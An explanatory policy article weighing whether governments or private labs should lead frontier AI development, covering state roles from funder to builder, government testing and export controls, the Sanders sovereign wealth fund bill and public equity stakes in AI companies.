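# Can Governments Lead Frontier AI Development? The Roles of States and Private Labs

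## What it means for a government to lead AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, work through a physics problem and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Companies build nearly all frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. People in the field call these companies labs, or private labs when contrasting them with governments. Governments pay for some of the underlying science, buy the finished products and test some models before public release. Some people want governments to go further and lead development, which could mean anything from vetoing releases to running a public laboratory that trains its own models.

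### What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number attached, called a weight. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training. The network makes a prediction about an example, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across billions or trillions of examples. The result is in effect a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Stealing the weights is therefore worse than stealing a blueprint, because the thief gets the finished model.

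The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model, which gives it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training makes the model useful, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in areas such as maths and code, answers that a program confirms are correct. It takes less computing than pre-training but a great deal of human work. Finally, engineers add filters, tools and an interface, and the company releases the product.

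Building a leading AI system takes data, skilled people, money and compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them). The same survey puts the cost of acquiring all this from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Recent gains have come less from size than before, and more from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. That probably makes tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of people and teams, more valuable, so a government with plenty of chips but no experienced team would struggle to build a leading system.

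A developer content to come second can use distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" at what may be a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it can narrow a gap but can't by itself open a lead. A country may well end up with a decent model of its own this way without leading AI development.

### How the work moved to companies

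Universities and companies shared AI research about evenly until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood in *Study*, an MIT article about the work of Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, whose 2023 paper in *Science* traced the change. Much of the university funding was public, and in the United States a good deal of it came from the Defense Department's research agency.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, shifted AI research toward companies. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won the best-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network that ran on two graphics cards. Google hired the team the following year. Deep learning worked better at larger scale, and companies already had data from serving customers and money for chips and salaries. By the time of the *Science* paper, about 70% of new AI PhDs in its data went into industry, up from roughly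 20% two decades earlier. Companies' models were 29 times larger on average than academic ones, and companies made 96% of the very largest.

Universities have kept a place in other sciences where companies spend heavily. In pharmaceuticals, academics look for new drug targets at a manageable cost, and companies pay for the clinical trials. Thompson argues that AI work can't be divided this way, because a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which the company owns and a university could not afford to train. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a later Brookings paper, also describes a few companies erasing a once-typical division of labour.

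Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has the newest figures. It counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which industry made 87, or 91.6%. Academia made one, industry and academia together made five, and two fall under "other"; the table has no separate line for governments. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the figures show a pattern, not a complete count. The 91.6% share is not a fall from the earlier 96%, which covered only the largest models.

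### Seven roles for the state

A government can take several roles in AI development, which differ roughly by how much of the work the state takes on, from least to most.

1. Funder: it pays for research that others carry out.
2. Customer: it buys AI systems and bargains over the terms of use.
3. Tester: it examines models, often before release.
4. Regulator: it can stop or delay a release.
5. Part-owner: it holds shares in a company.
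6. Director: it sets the goals and technical terms for work that companies do.
7. Builder: public institutions train the model themselves.

Funding is the oldest role governments have played in AI development. Eastwood reports that in May 2023 the US government announced $140 million from the National Science Foundation for seven National AI Research Institutes. Such funding supports research and trains people, but it gives the government no say in what OpenAI trains next.

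A government has more leverage as a customer, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed the limits of that leverage. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. Anthropic went to court. A very large customer can therefore harm a lab by leaving, but the Pentagon had not got the terms it wanted.

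In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models from labs that take part voluntarily. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so the new ones brought in all five major US labs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

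Blocking a release is a much greater power, and the Commerce Department used it on 12 June 2026. Citing national security, it applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred the company from giving access to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. According to Kahn, officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5; Anthropic considered the flaw narrow. The company said it wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process, but that the department had not followed such a process. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced.

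There are still few examples of governments owning part of an AI company. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites the US government's stake in Intel, reports that India may take a small share of the AI company Sarvam in return for public support, and reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5%. Only the Intel stake already exists, and Intel is a chipmaker rather than an AI lab.

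South Korea has gone further as a director. According to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026), its science ministry launched a project in June 2025 to produce domestic models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Companies build the models, while the ministry supplies chips, scores the results and eliminates teams. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because Naver had adapted existing foreign models and the rules required training from scratch, as The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reported. In August it dropped Motif Technologies, whose model ranked tenth in the world on one widely used index and first among those from outside the United States and China. The ministry dropped Motif because it scored lower on usability, according to The Korea Times'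 *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). An investor seeking the strongest model might have kept Motif, but the decision was the ministry's, and it gave more weight to practical use. By the end of September, Nam writes, the government was reviewing whether to hold the final round, though the minister said that the project would continue.

In July 2026, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS) released Apertus 1.5, the latest version of a language model whose data, code and training process are open to inspection. CSCS (2026) presents it as an alternative to commercial models. It is public AI in the full sense, because public bodies made it on a public machine for public purposes. The scale is modest. EPFL's *Apertus* puts CSCS's contribution to the language model and related research at over 10 million chip-hours,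 enough to keep 10,000 chips busy for about six weeks. That is near the bottom of the range for a single frontier pre-training run. A government can also fund or own a laboratory and let a university or company run it, with its own staff and pay. This is called a contractor-operated laboratory.

Ownership and control are separate at several points on this ladder. The Commerce Department took two models off the market without owning any part of the company that made them, and the Korean ministry sets technical rules for private firms. A 5% stake in OpenAI in non-voting shares, by contrast, would make the US government a part-owner but give it no more power over a release than it had before. Kalash wants such stakes to be passive, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once has a reason to regulate its own investment leniently. Part-ownership ranks as high as it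 does on the ladder only because larger stakes bring votes. The ladder ends with nationalisation, the transfer of the whole company to the state.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the contest has already shifted from ownership of labs to the authority to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It describes the United States as well into soft nationalisation, in which companies remain private but state control grows through contracts, access rules and vetoes. It calls China's approach "state steering" instead, because Beijing can shape what its labs do through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of compute, and so has little need to seize them.

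### State capacity

Which of these roles a government can fill depends on its state capacity, meaning its ability to carry out its decisions. For AI, that capacity consists of staff, money, information and legal authority. A legislature can create authority with one vote, but a team of specialists takes years to assemble, and the labs hold most of the information. States are therefore often strong in one of these areas and weak in another.

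A good example is the American testing unit, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), receives. Transformer puts the gap at nearly six to one. No lab or federal agency has a legal duty to heed the unit's findings. The Commerce Department had both these experts and legal power of its own. The unit seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but by Transformer's account its results had little influence on the decision.

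A government with authority over AI development can still fail to lead it if it lacks staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would make government evaluation mandatory before every frontier release. Developers could release anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline, so the requirement would be binding only when the agency had enough people and tools to keep up. Hiring those people is hard where pay caps and slow procedures make government uncompetitive, a problem described in America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Korea's problem is more a lack of money. The ministry planned to supply about 1,000 advanced chips in the second half of 2026. Even if each of the three remaining teams gets that many, a frontier lab uses at least ten times as many for pre-training alone.

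The least visible thing governments lack may be information. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their largest models, how much data went into them or how long training took. Outsiders know least about models that a company uses internally but has not released, so a regulator with full power over releases could be unaware that a lab was already using a much stronger system. The law can force companies to disclose some of this information. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise contracts and direct production for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results with the government.

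According to the Cairo Review, Beijing has far more power to coerce its companies than Washington does, but China's best engineers work in private firms, and a clumsy takeover might drive them away or slow them down.

### Four positions

One camp would leave private labs in the lead because it believes they have the people, capital and speed, and that state direction would mostly get in the way. Another wants public laboratories or public ownership because companies neglect work that serves the public but earns little. A third expects frontier AI's military and intelligence value to bring it under state control regardless of what anyone prefers. Some in this camp favour a national AI project, a single government-directed effort often compared to the Manhattan Project. A fourth would let companies keep building under the supervision of expert public agencies. OpenAI itself argues in *A blueprint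 for a federal framework* that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules.

Much of the disagreement between the camps is about facts. They disagree about whether a government can hire people whom the labs pay so well, and whether it can find the money and the compute. They also interpret the results of earlier public programmes to build advanced technology differently. It is unclear whether the law would let a state take over a lab, and whether the staff would stay if it did. Another question is whether government control of the most capable models would make everyone else safer.

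## The case for leaving development to private labs

People who want private labs to keep the lead usually argue both that governments can't direct frontier AI well and that they shouldn't direct it even if they could. *No One Can Control the Future*, an essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, combines the two claims in its last line: "No one can, or should, control the future." They should be considered separately, because a government could answer the charge of incompetence by hiring good people, but that wouldn't show that it ought to be in charge.

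Much of this writing responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 proposal that the largest AI companies give half their shares to a public fund. The writers often use "nationalisation" loosely. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts minority shareholdings and profit-sharing deals as a soft form of nationalisation. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* applies the word to a single set of federal rules. Many of their arguments are therefore against regulation as well as state ownership.

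### Discovery by competition

Nobody knows in advance which AI methods, products or firms will turn out best. Thierer argues that the best ones emerge in a market where many firms try different things and most of them fail. Officials with a stake in the industry would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Some of today's leading labs were unknown to the public a few years ago, so officials probably would not have picked them.

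In a Cato Institute essay, *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) recall a 1998 headline on how Yahoo had won the search wars and a 2007 headline asking whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. They ask what would have happened if the government had invested in either company as its champion. *Reason* adds the example of Facebook, which 71% of American teenagers used in 2014–15 and 32% in 2022. This example is weaker than it looks because Facebook's owner had also bought Instagram, so the company may not have lost ground even though Facebook did.

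The argument works well against a government that picks one champion. Private investors backed Yahoo and MySpace, but others were backing Google and Facebook at the same time, and they didn't have to agree on which company to fund. The argument works less well against a government that pays several teams to compete. Frontier AI has only a handful of serious developers, so the choice may be between five private developers and three subsidised ones. South Korea's project keeps rival teams, though its ministry still had to decide what to reward, as Motif found.

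Supporters also think that competition keeps the United States ahead of China. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, published by NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, argues that a democracy can't beat an authoritarian state at directing AI development and shouldn't try. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asks what would stop AI work from moving to countries with lighter rules if all it needs is space, power, cooling and money. Even in China, where the state steers the industry, companies build most of the systems.

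The US administration has mostly favoured leaving development to private labs. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) describes President Trump's approach as deregulatory, and *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) criticises him for saying that AI needs no regulation. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order on government review of new models when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, called him. According to R&D World, they argued that the order's 90-day review window would slow American labs. Trump cancelled the signing. Under the order he signed on 2 June, the government asks companies for their models up to 30 days before release, and they may decline. But the administration has been less hands-off than this suggests. Trump was discussing public stakes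 in AI companies that same week, and ten days later the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models.

### Knowledge, pay and procurement

The Daily Economy borrows its argument about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the information needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central office can collect it. AI companies receive billions of queries and corrections from users, and they can fix or withdraw a faulty feature quickly. A federal board would receive a small part of this information, and it would receive it late.

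Hayek's point applies better to products than to research. A company can learn from user feedback that its chatbot gives bad legal advice, but not much about which training method to try next. A small group of senior researchers makes that decision, much as a planner would. In research, officials mainly lack those researchers' tacit knowledge, along with the technical details that labs no longer publish. A state could in principle hire the researchers and require labs to disclose the details.

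The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that a government model "would be obsolete before it was finished". The US tax agency recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, including moving off a programming language that private companies have almost abandoned. Healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance website, failed at launch after years of preparation. A government lab would have to compete for engineers with the richest companies in history and choose data-centre sites that suited powerful legislators. It might also have to buy American equipment or employ only union staff.

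Switzerland's public institutions did finish Apertus, but they worked on a far smaller scale than a frontier lab. The American examples are also large administrative systems. A contractor-operated laboratory can avoid some civil-service rules on pay and purchasing, though judging how much that helps requires looking at the evidence on hiring and the record of earlier public programmes.

The Daily Economy also warns that unpredictable government drives away private investment. It cites the historian Robert Higgs, who attributed weak investment in the late 1930s to "regime uncertainty", owners' fear that the rules on property and earnings would keep changing. The June order against Anthropic is a good example of an action that would worry investors in this way.

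### Political direction

Even a competent agency answers to politicians. Thierer reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He expects similar pressure on AI labs, which would then put more effort into pleasing officials and less into improving their models. Huddleston and DeHaven share Kalash's worry about lenient regulation, and add that government buyers may favour a company the state holds shares in.

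Thierer's best evidence comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board that set airline routes and fares. Kahn found it so protective of the airlines that he helped abolish it. The airlines were privately owned, so this is evidence about close economic regulation rather than public ownership.

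OODA Loop's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* excerpts an opinion piece that makes the same complaint about research. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb programme in 1946 and put weapons ahead of civilian electricity. The piece claims that the opposite priority could have made electricity nearly free for consumers, which is speculative. The government wanted weapons in the early Cold War, so the commission distorted nuclear research only by the standard of what consumers would have chosen. Someone who wants AI for national defence may not accept that standard.

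### The liberty objection

Sacks gives the starkest warning about state-owned AI. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports a June 2026 post in which he told conservatives that "central government AI" should frighten them more than a central bank digital currency. He wrote that such a system could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity, watch citizens and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He added that beating China would be no victory if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

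The danger comes from combining a company's power with a government's. A company with a widely used model can shape what people read, and it may keep a record of what they ask. A government can arrest people and withdraw licences. As long as the two are separate, users can switch to another company's model, and the company can refuse the government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Huddleston and DeHaven ask how that dispute would have gone if the government had been a large shareholder as well as a customer. They also worry that a public stake could give officials access to user data they couldn't otherwise obtain.

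The economist Tyler Cowen extends the worry to how governments treat foreigners. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk, greater than any from the AI companies, is that the government with the strongest AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as an example of America misusing its power.

A government can commit this kind of abuse without ownership. In Thierer's own example, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission used only regulatory powers to threaten broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The objection is really to state control, and those who raise it differ over how much control they can accept. Dean Ball, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would have the government supervise labs roughly as it supervises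 banks. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), he rejects state ownership because it risks eventual tyranny.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the more extraordinary a government measure is, the stronger its justification must be. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't yet happened, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

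Supporters of private development mainly fear that government restrictions would keep expanding. A government that wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and might go on to control what researchers publish. Nuclear controls were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, while the methods for building AI are widely known. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

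One could object that chips are a physical bottleneck for frontier training. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but they think public models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so the controls gain little time. Their argument would be much weaker if the gap were several years. They also consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild; they oppose strong controls on what companies may release.

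### If governments could do it well

If a state built an able agency with enough compute, the arguments about knowledge, pay and procurement would lose most of their force, but the liberty objection would be stronger because the state would have more power to abuse. The two lines of argument are in some tension, because a government would struggle to rewrite history with a model that was obsolete by the time it was released.

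Supporters of private development can consistently believe both that governments are bad at building AI and that they are dangerous when they seize it. A state could take over a working lab and gain its capabilities without building anything, at least until the staff left. Someone who holds both views should be no happier with a well-run public lab than with a bad one, whereas someone who objects only to incompetence should drop that objection if a government becomes competent.

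### What the state already supplies

Private labs depend on government more than defenders of the private model suggest. Foreign Affairs' *The AI Grand Bargain* credits much of the American lead to a decade of letting companies operate on their own. But the labs drew on publicly funded research before and during that decade, and Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, also cites electricity infrastructure and tax incentives. Washington's restrictions on chip exports to China hold back the labs' rivals. The labs also need permits for data centres, and some sell to the military. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, complains that big AI companies want unconditional government support while treating any restraint on them as a threat to national security.

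Reason replies that "use does not equal debt": everyone builds on roads, schools and earlier inventions, and this gives the state no right to a company's output. That is a fair answer to Sanders, who bases his claim to ownership partly on the human writing and art that went into the models. Supporters can also argue that a research grant doesn't determine what a lab builds, and that a permit only removes an obstacle the state created.

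America's lead in AI does not show that leaving companies alone works. Companies directed the development, but they had public help, and nobody has tested how they would have done without it.

### Harms that fall on other people

Competition gives a lab much stronger reasons to avoid harms that cost it money than harms that fall on others, which economists call externalities. To use made-up numbers, suppose a lab could delay a model for three months of safety work, at a cost of $100 million in sales. Without the work, there is a 1% chance that the model causes $50 billion of damage, an expected loss of $500 million. If the work would remove that risk, the delay is worth its cost to society. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the lab bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, so even a lab with no ill intent has a financial incentive to release the model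 without the work.

Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that labs underinvest in safety for this reason and because of pressure to outpace competitors. A lab that waits may lose customers to a competitor. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that people who feared reckless corporate development founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and argue that market incentives then co-opted them.

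The Daily Economy answers that reputation and the courts already discipline companies. Users leave a product that harms them, existing law covers fraud and breaches of privacy, and judges can deal with new kinds of injury case by case. This is plausible for frequent, visible harms to customers, but much less so for a rare disaster, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The victims may never have used the product, and a court can't collect more than the company has.

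In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but considers Anthropic's own standard woefully inadequate, and objects that the strategy also speeds up the race for more powerful AI. Amodei doesn't rely on the strategy alone. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios report, quotes him as saying that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies.

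Kapoor and Narayanan would reduce the damage from attacks that use AI instead of restricting the labs. They want hospitals, schools and power grids to get help finding flaws in their software, and they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials. These defences help whichever model an attacker uses. But the defences require money, legislation and coordination between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at all of this. A state that is too weak to supervise labs may also be unable to protect the public from their products.

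A better reply is that regulators have skewed incentives too. The Daily Economy points out that people blame an agency for harm it allowed but rarely for a useful drug or tool it delayed. Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Sacks calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", since large labs can absorb fixed compliance costs that makers of small custom models can't. Critics on the other side share part of this worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Amodei to set the pace.

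Regulatory capture is a good reason to keep companies from drafting their own rules, and perhaps to exempt small developers, but it doesn't reduce the harm labs cause to others. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation to public ownership, and a well-designed version of either could make a lab pay for more of that harm. One can therefore accept the whole argument about externalities and still want companies to build frontier AI.

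## The case for public laboratories and public ownership

Supporters of public AI worry about the same harms and conclude that companies shouldn't be in charge. They think the public should share the profits and have a say in what gets built, because it paid for much of the science and will bear much of the damage if AI goes wrong. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had long seemed to him that a government project might be a better way to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as capable as people across most kinds of work). According to Futurism, he also said "I obviously don't know" and that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

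Some supporters want public bodies to build models alongside the companies. Others want the public to own shares in the companies, or want the government to turn them into public laboratories. The usual arguments support some of these proposals better than others. Because the public paid for the research, it has a reason to claim some of the profits, which a tax could collect. Because it bears the risk, it has a reason to want a veto over dangerous releases. Neither argument shows that a government should train models itself. The case for that depends on believing that companies leave important work undone, or that a government can't safely depend on them.

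### A public option

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, argued for public AI in the United States in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). In passages that Lockwood reproduces, the paper proposes that the government own and operate parts of the AI supply chain, including cloud computing, data and models. It also proposes regulating private AI companies like public utilities. They would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the law might bar a single company from combining chipmaking, data centres and model development. The paper compares such a combination to a railroad that owns a coal mine and charges rival mines ruinous rates.

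The security argument is that a contractor may withhold something essential because its leaders disagree with government policy. The paper's example is Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. A government with its own models would have a fallback and staff who could judge what companies were selling it. It could also work on problems such as veterans' benefits, which companies neglect because the work earns them little.

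Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry, asked in 2024 when a major technology company had ever withheld a product for political reasons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic two years later is a partial answer, although Trump, not Anthropic, ended federal use of the models. Agencies lost access to a leading system, and a public model would have helped if it had been good enough to replace that system.

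Lockwood's main objection is that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" the paper expects do not exist in AI. He also thinks the paper does not account for how the government already gets advanced computing. The Energy Department owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it, and companies such as IBM build the machines. This is a good objection to a government that tries to do everything itself, but a weaker one to public AI in general, because a contractor-operated laboratory would still be public.

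He is more persuasive on cost. Most of the money would go into data centres and models, and comparatively little into applications for veterans or the poor. An agency that wants to process benefit claims faster could adapt an existing open-weight model, so the neglected-problems argument supports public applications more than a public frontier model. The security argument gives some support for building a public frontier model, because even though nobody can withdraw a model the government has already downloaded, the government would still rely on someone else's choices about how to train it.

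A public option would let the state direct the technical development of its own model, but it would give the state no income from OpenAI or Anthropic and no say over what they release. It also wouldn't remove any danger posed by private models, which may be why the Vanderbilt paper combines public AI with regulation.

### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would create a state-owned investment fund that would hold half of every company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, which would presumably break up Google.

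Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the Treasury. The company would keep its cash, but each existing shareholder's stake would be halved. The tax would apply again whenever the company issued shares to investors or employees, so those new shares wouldn't dilute the government's half.

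Sanders calls AI a public resource because it learned from human writing and art. He models his proposed fund on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. But Alaska's government owns much of the land the oil comes from, while individual authors own most of the books AI learned from. If companies took their work without paying, the obvious remedy is to pay the authors, many of whom aren't American. A dividend for every American would instead pay people who wrote nothing and leave out foreign authors. The public's claim is stronger for research that American taxpayers funded.

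In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that a 5% annual payout, or $350 billion, would give everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Unless the fund sold shares, which the bill doesn't require, the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Some chipmakers are very profitable, but *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Early payments would probably be much smaller than $1,000 unless the fund sold shares and gave up the votes that came with them.

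Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would indeed pay nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. But the fund would shrink if share prices fell, and so would the payments people had come to expect.

Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with at most four members from the same party. The commission would vote the shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency.

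The bill has made little progress. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and in August BillTrack50 (2026) still listed one sponsor and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Democrats won Congress in the November midterms, but unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

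### What 5%, 10% and 50% would buy

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gives a price for such stakes. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Suppose Anthropic gave the government new ordinary shares with one vote each, and all its other shares were ordinary too. New shares add to the total, so a stake of *s* requires *s*/(1 − *s*) new shares for each existing one.

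| Stake | New shares per 100 existing | Value at $1.5 trillion | What the votes can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | $75 billion | Little, except in a very close vote |
| 10% | 11.1 | $150 billion | Tip a close vote |
| 50% | 100 | $750 billion | Block mergers and charter changes, and usually win board elections |

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders elect the directors and vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. The directors choose the chief executive. Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model. A government that owned 5% or 10% of a company would receive that share of any dividends and could ask to inspect some company records. It would have no right to a board seat unless it negotiated one.

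With exactly half the votes, the government could block anything that needs a majority, but it would need one more vote to pass anything. It could still win every contested board seat, because the candidate with the most votes usually wins and many small shareholders don't vote. Sanders's first outline, as Fortune (2026) described it, provided for equal board seats. The bill instead requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be the whole board. A company that underpaid the tax would have to hand over enough shares to bring the government's stake to 60%.

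Companies can change these results by giving some shares extra votes or the right to choose directors. Sanders's plan would address this by taking half of each class of share. A government can also get special rights with little or no ownership. The U.S. government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions, a power that 10% of the ordinary shares would not give it.

Even a government that controlled the board couldn't simply give it orders. All directors, even those chosen by one large shareholder, owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole. They may give some weight to other interests, especially in a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. But a director who delayed a profitable model only because officials wanted a delay might face a lawsuit. The bill would let the government's representatives put public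 goals ahead of profit and protect them from being sued for doing so. Without such a clause, a 50% stake would be much less useful for making policy.

Technical direction would be even harder to get. Directors can replace the chief executive or refuse to fund a training run, but they need advisers who understand the work. The bill exempts the commission's staff from ordinary civil-service pay scales but caps their pay at a senior federal salary.

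### Intel and the offers to Washington

The best precedent for public ownership is the US government's small stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion and got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Cato Institute counted federal stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, up from roughly 20 in June. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* contrasts these stakes with the 2008 bank rescues, which Congress authorised. Tad DeHaven of Cato told CBS that the administration built its portfolio without congressional approval.

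The Intel deal shows that a government can quickly acquire part of an important technology company, and that the company's consent may not be entirely free. Trump suggested the stake days after calling for Intel's chief executive to resign. A similar deal would be harder with a leading lab. At Anthropic's offer price, the $8.9 billion paid for the Intel stake would buy about 0.6% of the company. To get a larger stake, the government would need a gift, a tax or an enormous purchase.

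OpenAI's Sam Altman floated the idea that each leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to a public fund (Moon, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that Altman had been pitching government ownership to officials well before Sanders went public. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS (2026). Kalash suggests that a company might volunteer equity because a small slice could cost it less than harsh regulation, an antitrust case or a public backlash.

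Trump has been interested but noncommittal. In June he told reporters that making the public a partner would be "a beautiful thing". *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that he answered "I might" when *TIME* asked him about stakes in the two companies. He rejected nationalising the labs in the same interview, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

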